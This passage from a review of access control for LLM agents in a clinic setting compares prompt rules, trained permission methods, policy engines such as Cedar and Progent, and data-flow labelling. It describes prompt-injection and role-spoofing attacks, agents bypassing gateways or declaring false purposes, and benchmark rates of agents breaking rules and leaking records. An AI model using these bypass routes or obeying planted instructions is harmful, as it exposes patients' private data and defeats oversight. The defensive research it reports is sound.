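| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 96.8% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Rules in the prompt | 9.0% | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Permit | 0.0% | 0.83 |
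| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 97.0% | 0.77 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rules in the prompt | 42.2% | 0.54 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Permit | 2.5% | 0.80 |

Permit greatly reduced leaks without making the answers much less useful. When users tried to override the rules, for example by telling the model to pretend they were administrators, the Llama model leaked data in 1.0% of cases with Permit and 14.0% with rules in the prompt. Sun and colleagues offer no formal guarantee and recommend using Permit alongside existing access controls.

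*Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a related method that requires no training. The software averages the model's activations for each department and uses the averages as reference points. When a request looks risky, the software shifts the activations towards the reference point for the user's department and away from the others. If the request looks risky enough, the software refuses it. With this method, false claims about a user's role succeeded in 8% to 10% of cases, compared with 28% to 31% when the prompt contained the rules.

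### Rewarding the right level of detail

A model may not need to refuse a whole question when a less detailed answer would be safe. In *Contextual Candour* (October 2026), Srivastav, Pape and colleagues train models to give each role a different amount of detail from the same record, which they call graduated disclosure. They argue that organisations cannot realistically separate ordinary from confidential facts in millions of documents where both appear in the same paragraph. A model's summary may also combine facts in a way that no source document does, so permissions on the sources don't determine who may read the summary.

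The enterprise dataset has 100 invented records divided into eight sensitivity layers. Interns may see only the first layer, analysts the first three, managers the first six and executives all eight. In one record, an intern may see that the company is building a mobile app, an analyst may also see its development cost, and only an executive may see a plan to switch off the current platform.

The clinical dataset contains 2,114 patient records with six layers, from identification to treatment. Administrative staff may access the first two layers, support staff the first four, and nurses and doctors all six. In both datasets, the model receives the entire record and the user's role.

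During training, the model writes answers and receives a reward for each, which makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. One part of the reward checks the answer's format. Another checks whether its content and detail suit the role, partly through the score

*R* = *α* *M*(authorised) − *β* *M*(unauthorised)

where *M* is the share of the answer drawn from authorised or unauthorised layers, and *α* and *β* are fixed weightings. A separate penalty applies to each forbidden fact. It is largest for a near-exact copy, smaller for a paraphrase and smallest for an approximation. Telling an intern that a secret $6.7 million budget is "about $7 million" would therefore still count as a leak.

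The table compares a model that has the policy in its prompt with the trained model. An appropriate answer is correct and leaks nothing.

| Dataset and model | Leaks: prompt | Leaks: trained | Appropriate: prompt | Appropriate: trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise, Qwen 2.5 14B | 46.5% | 6.3% | 48.5% | 90.3% |
| Enterprise, Llama 3.1 8B | 42.6% | 14.8% | 50.8% | 81.8% |
| Enterprise, Gemma 3 12B | 48.9% | 16.6% | 17.6% | 78.1% |
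| Clinical, Qwen 2.5 14B | 58.1% | 9.7% | 35.7% | 85.9% |
| Clinical, Llama 3.1 8B | 45.2% | 38.4% | 43.0% | 53.1% |
| Clinical, Gemma 3 12B | 52.6% | 27.2% | 38.3% | 67.7% |

Removing either main part of the reward raised Qwen's enterprise leak rate, which was 6.3% with both parts. The rate rose to 31.2% without the leak penalty and to 29.8% without the reward for suitable detail. In the second case, the model also gave similar short answers to every role.

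The average leak rates in the clinical test understate how often the models leak data to staff with restricted access. A third of the test questions come from nurses and doctors, who may see everything, so answers to them can hardly leak anything. The rate for the other two roles is about one and a half times the average, or roughly 15% for Qwen and 58% for Llama.

The clinical policy would also be wrong for Amina because it lets support staff learn a patient's psychological history and gives every doctor the full record. Srivastav and colleagues tested only nested roles, in which each senior role sees everything its juniors see and more. A rule that lets Dr Berg but not Dr Lind read one patient's notes doesn't fit that structure.

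### Replacing access-control schemes with one model

Zisad and Hasan (2026) argue in *LLMAC* that one trained model can replace separate access-control schemes. The model would learn from examples how access depends on a user's role, who owns a document and which steps people have already completed, and it would explain every decision in plain English. These explanations could help an auditor, or a doctor who wants to know why the system refused her request.

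Zisad and Hasan's experiment used seven rules for a homework system. For example, students could not review their own work, and nobody could grade homework before it had two reviews. A program generated 10,000 requests with decisions and explanations, and the researchers trained Mistral 7B on a tenth of the data. The model reached 98.5% accuracy, compared with 58.5% for attribute-based access control, 27.5% for a scheme in which owners set permissions, and 14.5% for role-based access control.

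These results are weak evidence against fixed rules. The program that generated the data computed every correct decision from the written policy, so by definition it would score 100%. The attribute-based baseline got every grading request wrong, but such an engine can apply the two-review rule if given the number of reviews as an attribute.

LLMAC's scores also match those of a program that allows uploads and refuses everything else, under a plausible mix of requests. Suppose the test had 200 requests: 26 permitted uploads, 38 attempts to replace homework, of which 3 were permitted, and 136 other requests, all forbidden. The program would make three mistakes, by refusing the permitted replacements. Its accuracy would be 98.5% and, averaged over the two decisions (allow and refuse), its precision would be 99.1%, its recall 94.8% and its F1 96.8%. LLMAC has the same four scores, so they cannot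 show that the model learned the conditions in the policy.

The explanations are also inconclusive. One gives the reason for a refusal as "Homework already submitted or user not the author", without specifying which applied. Zisad and Hasan acknowledge that the model is slower than a rule engine and leave tests of prompt injection to future work.

### When Amina withdraws Dr Berg's access

Suppose Amina changes psychiatrist and withdraws Dr Berg's access to her notes. Her new psychiatrist, Dr Holm, needs them. If the clinic uses an access list, an administrator replaces Dr Berg's name with Dr Holm's. The system then refuses the next request from Dr Berg's agent and accepts the next from Dr Holm's. The administrator can read the list to confirm the change, and access to every other record stays the same.

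A model that learned the notes in training has no such list to edit. The notes may have affected many weights that also serve other purposes, and those weights don't record who may receive each fact. Zhang and colleagues argue that restricted knowledge is too entangled with general abilities to separate without making the model worse.

Retraining the model without Amina's notes would be the wrong remedy, because she wants to block only one person from seeing them, and Dr Holm would lose access too. Unlearning, which is further training meant to remove the influence of particular data, would have the same problem.

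Separate adapters work better if the change involves a whole domain. Outside software keeps the list of domains each user may access, so the clinic could immediately remove a domain from Dr Berg's list. But if all psychiatric notes share an adapter, blocking one patient's notes this way would also block every other patient's. The clinic could train an adapter for each patient, but a psychiatrist with 80 patients would then need 80 adapters at once. With Union, the clinic would have to train a new combined adapter on the other 79 patients' notes to remove one patient's.

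Because Dr Berg is still a psychiatrist, the clinic using a role-aware model would need to create a separate role for Dr Berg, train the model on new examples, and check that its decisions about other staff had not changed. Almheiri and colleagues didn't test changes to roles after training, and Srivastav and colleagues also assume a fixed policy.

Permit and graduated disclosure make this case easier to handle if the clinic supplies the notes only when someone asks a question, because software can then stop supplying Amina's notes to Dr Berg's agent without retraining. The access list would then protect the notes, and the trained controls would still be useful for records that Dr Berg may see in part.

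Permissions also change often. If a clinic had 2,000 patients whose consents each expired once a year, about eight would expire every working day. An administrator could easily update eight entries in a list, but the clinic could hardly retrain and retest a model every day.

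## Experiments in which software checks each request

A policy engine can apply a change in permissions at the next request. It makes the same decision whenever it receives the same request and facts, which isn't guaranteed when a model judges the request itself. How much this protects Amina depends on how many of the clinic's rules the engine can apply and whether the facts it receives are true.

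### One tool call through the engine

Suppose Dr Lind's agent tries to read Amina's mental-health notes. If software checks each request before it reaches the chart system, this request goes through six steps.

1. The model writes a tool call that names the tool and the record.
2. A gateway intercepts the call before it reaches the chart system.
3. The gateway assembles the facts: who is asking, what action they want, which record it concerns and what the circumstances are. Dr Lind's identity comes from her login, the label on the notes from the chart system, and any declared emergency from the clinic's own register.
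4. The engine tests its rules against these facts.
5. It combines the results into one decision, "allow" or "deny".
6. If the decision is "allow", the gateway runs the call and returns the notes. Otherwise it returns a refusal message, and the model can try something else.

The cloud provider Amazon Web Services made such a gateway check generally available to customers in March, according to its *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026). Customers write the rules in Cedar, an open-source policy language, or have software translate them from plain English.

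A detailed refusal message helps the agent recover, but it can also reveal that restricted notes exist, as with addiction records.

### A clinic rule in Cedar

The record layer reserves Amina's mental-health notes for Dr Berg. In Cedar, the clinic could combine a general permission with a prohibition for notes that carry a particular label:

```
permit (
    principal,
    action == Action::"readRecord",
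    resource
)
when { principal in resource.careTeam };

forbid (
    principal,
    action == Action::"readRecord",
    resource
)
when { resource.label == "psychiatrist-only" }
unless { principal == resource.psychiatrist };
```

Here "principal" is the person whose authority the agent uses, and "resource" is the record. The first rule lets members of a patient's care team read that patient's records. The second blocks everyone except the named psychiatrist from records with the label. If Amina changes psychiatrist, an administrator edits the field in her record without changing the rule.

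According to Cedar's documentation, the language uses deny-overrides, so a "forbid" that applies defeats every "permit", and it denies any request that no rule permits. With Dr Lind and Dr Berg on the care team, the two rules give these results:

| Request | Permit | Forbid | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dr Lind reads Amina's heart medication | Applies | Does not apply | Allow |
| Dr Lind reads the mental-health notes | Applies | Applies | Deny |
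| Dr Berg reads the mental-health notes | Applies | Does not apply | Allow |
| Dr Chen reads Amina's heart medication | Does not apply | Does not apply | Deny by default |

The order of the rules makes no difference, unlike in EPAL. To let Dr Chen read the notes in an emergency, the clinic must both add the emergency to the "unless" clause and write a separate permission for doctors on duty. An "unless" clause only switches off the prohibition and does not grant access, as AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains.

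The prohibition above fails if the notes carry the label but nobody has filled in the psychiatrist field. Cedar then can't evaluate the "unless" clause, and it ignores any rule that produces an error. Only the permission remains, so Dr Lind's agent gets the notes. Cedar's designers chose this behaviour because denying every request when one rule fails could let a single faulty rule shut down a working application. The clinic can avoid the problem by first testing whether the field exists, or by having the gateway refuse any request for which Cedar reports an error. Cedar's validator, which compares rules with a description of the data, also catches many such mistakes in advance.

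In *Cedar*, Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024) modelled the Cedar language in the proof assistant Lean and proved properties such as default denial. They also built a tool that compares two sets of rules using an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that meet logical conditions. In their example, someone rewrites a rule that stops interns from creating task lists, and the new version also stops them from seeing the lists they own. The solver finds a request for which the old and new rules give different results. Such checks took about 75 milliseconds on average, so the clinic could check after every edit whether anyone had gained access to a record.

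### How many rules software can enforce

Cedar handles labels and care teams well, but a clinic also has rules about tone, necessity and procedure. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) investigates how much of a realistic policy can be covered by fixed checks.

The researchers began with 80 benchmarks for the safety and security of agents that use tools. Of these, 49 gave the agent no rules and 19 gave only broad goals, such as declining to reveal "private" information without defining it. These two groups make up 85% of the benchmarks. Only seven included requirements that someone could verify from the agent's actions, and the remaining five were unclear. One benchmark expected an agent to refuse a question about whether recent discussions qualified a sales lead but to answer an almost identical question in another task, and no written rule could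 produce both results.

Hong and colleagues then examined individual requirements in three benchmarks. They set aside sentences that only gave information or that the agent could not fulfil by any action.

| Benchmark | Agent's job | Requirements that fixed checks can enforce |
|---|---|---|
| τ²-Bench | Airline customer service | 42 of 51 (82%) |
| CAR-bench | Voice assistant in a car | 17 of 18 (94%) |
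| MedAgentBench | Medical records | 34 of 57 (60%) |

Overall, fixed checks could enforce 93 of the 126 requirements (74%). Of those, 88 (95%) needed only simple methods, such as checking a tool's arguments, asking the user for confirmation through ordinary code, or replying from a template. The other five, all medical, needed software that tracks earlier steps or the movement of data.

The medical figure is the most relevant to the clinic but the least certain. MedAgentBench had no safety policy, so Hong and colleagues used language models to write one, which no clinician reviewed. A hospital's own policy might contain more rules about judgement, or more about roles and dosages.

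The 33 requirements that fixed checks could not enforce fell into four groups:

- **Manner.** A medical assistant should stay neutral and avoid offering medical judgement.
- **Unsupported statements.** An airline agent should not give information that neither the customer nor its tools supplied.
- **Order of a conversation.** The agent should ask for the customer's details before the details of the trip.
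- **Common sense.** The agent should not offer compensation unless the customer explicitly asks for it, which requires someone to interpret "explicitly".

An organisation can rewrite some of these rules so that software can enforce them. Hong and colleagues suggest blocking the compensation tool until the customer's reply is exactly the word "compensation". Software can check that, but the tool would stay blocked for a customer who writes "I want my money back". The clinic could replace "send the cardiologist only what is needed" with "send only entries labelled cardiology". The new rule would keep Dr Berg's notes out of the email, but it would also leave out the antidepressant that might affect Amina's heart.

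### What happened when software enforced the rules

In their third study, Hong and colleagues ran agents with and without the checks. Every agent had the full policy in its prompt, so the comparison shows what the checks add to written instructions. The first column of figures gives the share of tasks in which an agent without checks broke at least one enforceable rule.

| Tasks and model | Violations without checks | Success without checks | Success with checks |
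|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |
| Medical with a manipulative user, GPT-5 | 62% | Not measured | Not measured |

In another medical version, the agent wrote its own web requests instead of using a separate tool for each job. Violations rose to 39% in ordinary tasks and 78% with a manipulative user, the highest rate in the study. This suggests that narrow tools prevent some errors even without added checks.

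With the checks on, violations inevitably fell to zero, because the same checks defined a violation and blocked it. Some of the violations without checks may have been harmless, because Hong and colleagues counted a run as unsafe if the agent could not supply an extra detail that a check needed, such as a customer's identity. The high violation rates without checks still show that a precise rule in a prompt was poor protection for these two models.

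The effect on task success is more informative because the checks could have raised or lowered it. Success rose in all four comparisons in the table, although the GPT-5 airline gain was one task out of 50 and neither airline result was statistically significant. Hong and colleagues think the refusal messages helped by telling agents what was wrong, so that an agent that would have finished with a forbidden action tried a permitted one instead.

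Badly fitting checks can have the opposite effect. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested a different set of code-based checks, ToolGuard, on airline tasks with the newer GPT-5.4. First-attempt success rose from 87% to 97% on tasks where the agent was supposed to refuse, but fell from 43% to 21% on tasks where it was supposed to make a permitted change. The two studies used different checks, models and versions of the tasks, so the cause of the difference is unclear. Before switching a check on, an organisation should therefore measure how many legitimate requests it refuses as well as how many violations it blocks.

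### Permissions that change during a task

General rules can leave an agent with far more access than a given task needs. In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), a language model writes a narrower policy for each task, and fixed software enforces it. Each rule allows or forbids one tool when its arguments meet stated conditions. The software checks "forbid" rules first, blocks any tool call that no rule covers, and by default returns an error explaining the refusal.

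When Dr Lind requests a summary to send to Amina's cardiologist, the model might start with a policy that allows searches of Amina's chart, a directory lookup, and email to any address at the city hospital. The directory then returns the cardiologist's address, and the model proposes limiting email to that address. Next, the agent opens a scanned letter containing a planted instruction to forward the file elsewhere. If the model follows the instruction, it may propose adding the attacker's address to the policy.

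Before applying either change, Progent compares the old and new policies with an SMT solver. If *A*(*P*) is the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows, the software applies a new policy *P*′ automatically only when

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

The first change passes because it only removes addresses. The second needs approval because it would allow a call that the old policy blocked. Between approvals, the set of permitted calls can only shrink, a property Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

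The comparison of policies and the check on each call are deterministic, but the model's choice of a starting policy, its proposed changes and a person's decision to approve an expansion are not. If the first policy allows email to anyone, the attacker's address is already in *A*(*P*), so the solver finds no expansion. Progent reduces this risk by showing the model only the user's request and the list of tools when it writes the first policy. If the user is honest, a planted instruction can't influence that step.

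Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on two collections of prompt-injection attacks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rates were 70.3% without it and 3.9% with it. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. But in these tests Progent approved every policy expansion automatically, to imitate a careless user. The results therefore show that GPT-4o usually wrote sensible policies even with the attacks in its context. They don't measure the protection that monotonic confinement provides, because automatic approval switches it off.

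Other AgentDojo settings help separate the two. When the first policy stayed fixed for the whole task, 2.5% of attacks succeeded. When a security-conscious reviewer checked the first policy and every expansion, no attacks succeeded. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would not have to approve most changes. Judging by the Norwegian override logs, that workload could still be too much for a hospital with thousands of agent tasks a day.

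The tests also provide limited evidence about confidentiality. On AgentDojo, the general policy allowed all non-sensitive, read-only tools. The experiment therefore mainly tested control over actions such as sending messages and money, whereas the sensitive step in the clinic is often reading data.

Progent also supports layers. An organisation, a developer and a user can each write a general policy with its own priority, above the policy for the task. Under the procedure Shi and colleagues describe, the engine checks a lower layer whenever the higher one has no matching rule, so the lower layer can allow a call that the higher one would have blocked by default. They state that a task policy can never allow more than the general policy does, but this holds only for explicit prohibitions.

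The engine also stops at the first layer with a matching rule. If the clinic ranked its organisation layer first, the engine would allow Dr Lind's request under the permission to read assigned patients' charts, without reaching the prohibition on Amina's notes. For the prohibition to apply, the clinic would have to rank the record layer above the organisation layer or put the prohibition in the same layer as the permission.

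### Procedures that need a model to follow them

Checking a single request can miss a step that the agent skipped earlier in the conversation. For example, a telephone company may require its agent to diagnose a fault, guide the customer through a repair and confirm that it worked, and the agent may be able to do all of this without changing an account.

Kang and colleagues turn such a policy into a graph of steps. Each time the user writes something, a second language model judges which steps are complete, and ordinary code stores the position in the graph. The agent then receives a reminder of the next step. In tests with GPT-5.4, the share of tasks completed correctly in all four attempts rose from 42% to 62%, averaged across airline, retail and telecom work. Most of the gain came from telecom, where the share rose from 19% to 61%. The retail gain was small and not statistically significant.

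PolicyGuide suits rules about the order of a conversation better than a fixed check does, but it doesn't guarantee that the agent follows them. The second model can misjudge a step. The software also intercepts only the first unauthorised change after each user message, so an agent that ignored the warning and immediately tried again would succeed. Even with guidance, only 56% of telecom runs both reached the right result and followed every required step, compared with 18% without it. A hospital could use PolicyGuide for an admission interview, but would need a separate hard check before the agent opened restricted notes.

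### Sorting the clinic's rules

Baracaldo's two scales help match each rule to a mechanism. Baracaldo recommends hard enforcement for a precise rule and accepts soft enforcement for a fuzzy rule when there is no better option. A precise rule should not rely on a prompt alone. Most of the clinic's rules have a precise part and a fuzzy part, so it helps to separate them.

| Clinic rule | Precise part, for the engine | Fuzzy part, for a model or a person |
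|---|---|---|
| The billing clerk's agent sees billing codes only | Return only the billing-code field | Almost none, if the codes have their own field |
| Only Dr Berg may read Amina's mental-health notes | Deny other users the labelled notes | Recognise the same facts in another document |
| No agent may send a chart outside the clinic | Check the recipient's address | Decide whether a summary amounts to a chart |
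| Doctors on duty may read any chart in an emergency | Check the rota and the emergency register | Declare the emergency and review the access |
| Send the cardiologist only what is needed | Limit which records the agent can fetch | Choose the relevant facts from those records |

Hard and soft methods can enforce the same rule together. In Baracaldo's example, a list of forbidden words catches exact matches, and a trained model looks for hateful speech that avoids those words. She warns against using the same model as both agent and guard, because whatever misleads it in one role can also mislead it in the other.

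*ActGov* (2026) describes software that applies fixed rules to each tool call but uses a language model to work out some of the facts, such as whether an argument came from the user or from an untrusted email. If the model gets this wrong, the software applies the correct rule to false information. Although the rules are fixed, the check is only as hard on Baracaldo's scale as its softest input, which here is the model's judgment.

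Conflicts between hard and soft rules are also unresolved. In Baracaldo's example, one policy stops an agent from sending email and another requires it to alert an emergency contact if someone is at risk of self-harm. A policy engine would block the email even if the model concluded that someone was in danger. The clinic would have to foresee the case and give the agent a permitted way to call for help, such as a tool that alerts the doctor on duty.

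### What the guarantee covers

A policy engine guarantees that calls passing through it get the decision its rules prescribe for the facts it receives, but the clinic's actual policy can still be violated when the engine works correctly.

The written rule may be wrong. *ToolGuardian* (2026) distinguishes determinism from correctness, and AWS's own guide contains an example of the difference. The guide describes a policy that limits refunds to "$500 or less", but its rule allows only amounts below 500, so the engine would refuse every refund of exactly $500. *ToolGuardian* recommends having independent authors write test cases and deliberately altering rules to check whether the tests detect the changes. For the clinic, a useful test case would be a set of mental-health notes with no psychiatrist listed.

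An agent can also get past the engine by declaring a false purpose. In *AgentCap* (2026), each request includes the agent's declared intent, and the engine checks whether the rules permit it. An agent misled by a planted instruction could declare "treatment" while collecting records for someone else. *AgentCap* also checks, among other things, whether an argument came from a trusted source, so it can permit a payment that the user requested but reject a recipient's name taken from a document. It lowers an agent's trust score after each refusal, which makes repeated attempts to find a gap visible.

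The engine may be given the wrong person or role. Cedar's security guide states that the language does not verify identity, so the application must do that first. It also warns against reusing usernames, because if one Alice leaves an organisation and another joins under the same name, the new Alice gets any of the old permissions that nobody removed. A similar problem affects the airline checks that Hong and colleagues built. To confirm that a customer owned a ticket, the cancellation tool compared the ticket's owner with a user identity that the model supplied. Through error or manipulation, the model could supply the owner's identity and pass the check. Taking the identity from the login would prevent this.

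An agent may be able to bypass the check. In *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, AWS promises deterministic enforcement for actions that go through its gateway. If the clinic's agent also had a command line and a database password, it could query the charts directly. Progent has the same limit when it runs as a separate proxy, because some agents have built-in tools that bypass it. Installing Progent inside the agent's code covers those tools but requires access to that code. *Agentao* adds a sandbox, a restricted environment for running programs, beneath its permission checks for shell commands and files. A clinic can protect itself more simply by giving the chart system's password only to the gateway.

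Even with these routes closed, sensitive data could still leak through the content of permitted messages. When Dr Lind's agent emails the cardiologist, the engine can check the address against an approved list, but the body of the email arrives as ordinary text, with no labels showing which sentences came from the cardiology entries and which from Dr Berg's notes.

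## Experiments that track data after the agent has read it

Dr Berg's agent may read Amina's mental-health notes, and it may email Dr Berg's colleagues, but it must not email them the notes. A policy engine that checks one call at a time would permit the read because Dr Berg is the named psychiatrist, and the email because the address belongs to a colleague. The notes could then reach someone the record layer excludes, even though each decision follows the rules.

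To prevent this, software has to record what the agent has read and compare it with what the agent tries to send. Computer scientists call this information-flow control, which goes back to Dorothy Denning's work in the 1970s.

### How labels follow the data

With data-flow tracking in place, the same task would go as follows.

1. The agent opens Amina's notes, which carry the label "Confidential".
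2. The software that runs the agent puts the same label on the agent's context.
3. The agent drafts an email. The draft inherits the strictest label in the context, so it is Confidential too.
4. Before the email leaves, the software compares its label with what the recipient may receive. The colleague may not receive Confidential psychiatric data, so the software blocks the email.

Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026), in *Agenra*, write a label as (*s*, *C*, *t*), where *s* is the sensitivity, *C* a set of categories such as "psychiatry", and *t* records whether the data came from a trusted source. When a piece of text draws on two inputs, its label is

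(*s*₁, *C*₁, *t*₁) ⊔ (*s*₂, *C*₂, *t*₂) = (max(*s*₁, *s*₂), *C*₁ ∪ *C*₂, *t*₁ ∧ *t*₂)

If the agent reads the notes and then a public leaflet from an unknown website, anything it writes afterwards is Confidential, belongs to the category "psychiatry" and counts as untrusted. The trust label helps against prompt injection, because a rule can stop an agent from taking important actions influenced by untrusted text.

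The method has to assume that every input affects every output. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), nobody can yet determine which of a language model's inputs a given output draws on, so the output has to carry the labels of all of them. Rewording the data therefore doesn't remove its labels. If the agent summarizes the notes in one vague sentence, that sentence is still labeled Confidential.

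An action can also reveal data that its text doesn't contain. Suppose an agent goes through a list of patients who take lithium and sends each a standard reminder about blood tests. Anyone who sees the recipients learns who takes lithium, even though the wording is harmless. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that keep data between requests, deals with this by giving every step inside a loop the label of the list the loop runs through.

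### When the agent can send almost nothing

Labels easily become more restrictive, but they don't loosen by themselves. Once Dr Berg's agent has read the notes, every later email in the task is labelled Confidential, even one that only proposes a time for lunch. In *APPA* (2026), another tracking system, updates to a task's label can only make it more restrictive. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) notes that an agent's context quickly becomes too restricted to be useful.

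One remedy is to keep the data out of the main model's context. A separate model without tools reads the notes and stores a summary in a variable, such as "summary_1". The main model can then file the summary in Amina's chart without reading it. CaMeL, a system of this type, fixes its plan before any data arrives, so nothing the agent reads can change it.

*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) uses a programming language to enforce the separation. The agent acts by writing short Haskell programs, and a type checker rejects any program that could take a kind of action that isn't permitted. An existing Haskell library tracks labels as the program runs. The agent can have an isolated sub-agent read sensitive data and return a sealed result, which doesn't raise the main task's label. Unlike CaMeL's isolated model, the sub-agent can use tools, subject to its own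 label.

The agents completed far fewer tasks with the policies on. On 21 office-messaging tasks without attacks, the Haskell system, ELBA, completed 14 to 18 with its policies off, depending on the model, and 8 to 10 with them on. CaMeL completed 13 to 17 with its policies off and 4 to 6 with them on. ELBA also took about three times as long as CaMeL because it calls the model again whenever new data arrives.

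The four models tested, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, resisted all the standard attacks even without policies. Zhou and colleagues therefore simulated a fully misled model by making the sub-agent carry out the attacker's text as though it were the user's request. The system resisted all 735 of these injections for every model with policies on, and between 425 and 621, depending on the model, with them off. The policies also reduced the number of legitimate tasks Opus 4.7 completed by about a third, from 523 of 735 to 351.

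### Lowering a label with permission

Some confidential data should be shared. Amina's cardiologist may need to know about the antidepressant recorded in her psychiatric notes, and Dr Berg may decide to tell him. Security researchers use the term "declassification" for an authorised lowering of a confidentiality label. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) pairs it with endorsement, which lets selected untrusted data be treated as trusted for a defined purpose.

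Agenra handles such a release through a small program that the organisation trusts. For the clinic, the program could copy only the medication field from the notes and label the copy "Public", while the notes themselves remain Confidential. (In Agenra's example policy, data must be Public to leave by email at all.) The clinic could then let the agent send the email only if:

- the text has the label Public;
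- the text came out of the trusted program, and isn't some other Public text;
- the address matches the one that the clinic's own directory returned;
- the agent has not already used its one permitted attempt.

The last condition makes the authorisation stateful, meaning that decisions depend on earlier calls. The engine deducts the attempt before the mail tool runs, so a failed email also counts. The clinic can also require Dr Berg to approve the exact message, and any edit would then need new approval.

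Shivakumar and colleagues proved that no email can be sent if a Confidential record contributed to it by a route that bypasses the trusted program. Each step on such a route gives its output a label at least as strict as its strictest input's, so the email would be Confidential, and the policy allows only Public ones. The proof assumes that the software knows every input to every step and that the trusted program works as intended. The second assumption would have failed if Dr Berg had typed "started after overdose in May" into the medication field, because the program would have labeled the overdose Public along with the drug.

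*Agent libOS* (2026) ties each release to one agent, one recipient and one exact message, so permission to send a medication list on Monday does not cover a longer list on Tuesday. It does not control what the recipient does with the message.

When each permission can be used only a limited number of times, widening one can block a legitimate task as well as allow a forbidden one. Suppose the clinic allows one email to the cardiologist and, further down the list, one to Dr Lind. Someone then widens the cardiologist's entry to cover both doctors. If the agent writes to Dr Lind first, Agenra uses up the widened entry because it comes first, and the agent can no longer email the cardiologist. The agent could also now send Dr Lind two emails, which the original list didn't allow. Agenra's checker looks for lost legitimate tasks before a change takes effect. In a test on 51 changes that the researchers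 wrote themselves, it approved all 21 that kept every legitimate task working and rejected the other 30. It treats whether a change allows forbidden tasks as a separate question.

In trials with live models, planted instructions made an unguarded Qwen agent send a raw private report in 15 of 20 runs, and an unguarded Hermes agent in 1 of 20. Agenra and a simpler guard the researchers wrote by hand both reduced these leaks to zero. But with or without a guard, Qwen completed only 5 of the 20 attacked tasks and Hermes 10. On GitHub tasks with newer Claude models, no attack succeeded even without a guard, so the trial could not show any security benefit. Agenra's speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since whole tasks of three to five calls took about 1 to 3 milliseconds, excluding the model's own time.

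### Rules over the whole history of a task

Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, keep a graph of everything that happens during a task. Their system, FORGE, which they released in February, records each message, tool call and result as an event and links it to the earlier events that may have influenced it. Before each action, the software tests rules written in Datalog, a logic language for querying databases. Adapted to the clinic, the rules could be:

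```
FromNotes(e) :- ReadsNotes(e).
FromNotes(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), FromNotes(f).
Deny(a)      :- SendsEmail(a), FromNotes(a).
```

The top line marks any event that reads the notes. The middle line passes the mark to every event that depends on a marked one, however many steps later. The bottom line blocks any email with the mark. In Palumbo and colleagues' version, the software blocks an outside email only if the agent has also read something untrusted. That condition suits defence against prompt injection, but it would let Dr Berg's agent leak the notes through simple misjudgement.

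The graph can cover several agents at once. In a drug-safety system, agents needed a supervisor's approval before querying US drug-label data, and approval for one agent session did not carry over to the next. Without FORGE, the agents made 40 unauthorised queries in 15 runs. With it they made none, and all 15 final answers were still correct. The average run time rose from 59 to 67 seconds because blocked agents had to ask for approval and try again.

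Labels still accumulate when a system records more history. FORGE links each of a model's outputs to every message in the model's context, so once an agent has read the notes, everything it writes carries their label. Palumbo and colleagues therefore compared a standard label policy with narrower "provenance" rules, which check whether the user asked for the action and whether its target came from an acceptable source. They used GPT-4o and the AgentDojo attacks, and in every case the software also repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

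| Added defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed under attack | Attacks that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.7% | 72.5% | 14.1% | 5.9 s |
| Label policy | 33.2% | 34.4% | 0.6% | 10.2 s |
| Provenance rules | 62.5% | 63.8% | 0.9% | 7.7 s |

The provenance rules stopped almost as many attacks as the label policy and let the agent complete nearly twice as many tasks. For example, they could let Dr Lind's agent email the cardiologist she had named even after it had read a suspicious letter. Even without an attack, they kept the agent from completing about a quarter of the tasks it could otherwise complete. They are also better suited to stopping hijacked actions than to keeping secrets. Even if Dr Lind chose the address, the email could still include the psychiatric notes, so the clinic would also need a rule about the email's body.

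### Telling the agent how to correct itself

In *Environment Steering* (September 2026), Summers, Raghunath and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost work by giving blocked agents better explanations. Their software stores the agent's prompts, tool calls and results as database tables, so a rule can refer to individual records. In one example, a user asks for Joyce's health records, but the agent can't find them and returns Jake's. A rule for such tasks permits a social security number in the answer only if it belongs to the patient the user named. When an answer breaks the rule, the software withholds it and tells the agent what was wrong and which records it may use.

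Averaged over the models tested, the attack success rate on four benchmarks fell from 30–74% to 0.2–14%. The largest drop, 67 percentage points, was on AgentLeak, which tests the disclosure of private records. AgentLeak doesn't measure whether the agent finished its task, so a rule that blocked too much would score just as well. Where the researchers could measure task success, it rose by 12.7 points on AgentDojo and 6.5 on AgentDyn, a harder set of tasks.

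The explanations caused the improvement. On AgentDyn with the model Qwen3 235B, three versions of the system stopped nearly every attack. Compared with no defence, ending the task at the first violation lowered task success by 36.2 points, telling the agent only that it had broken a security policy lowered it by 10.5 points, and giving it a specific explanation raised it by 6.5 points.

The social security rule searches the answer for the exact number. That is a reasonable test for a number, but an agent can express a diagnosis in many ways. For rules about meaning, Summers and colleagues let the software call a language model, which can make mistakes.

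### Checking whether a draft still contains the secret

A clinic that finds blanket labels too restrictive must have someone or something inspect the text. In an example from Palumbo and colleagues, a manager's agent asks whether Alex is free this week, and Alex's private agent drafts a reply that mentions doctor's appointments, dinner with his parents and stress over a failed pitch. A language model checks whether the draft gives reasons for Alex's availability and rejects it. The agent then rewrites the draft without access to the original messages, and the new reply gives only the times Alex is available.

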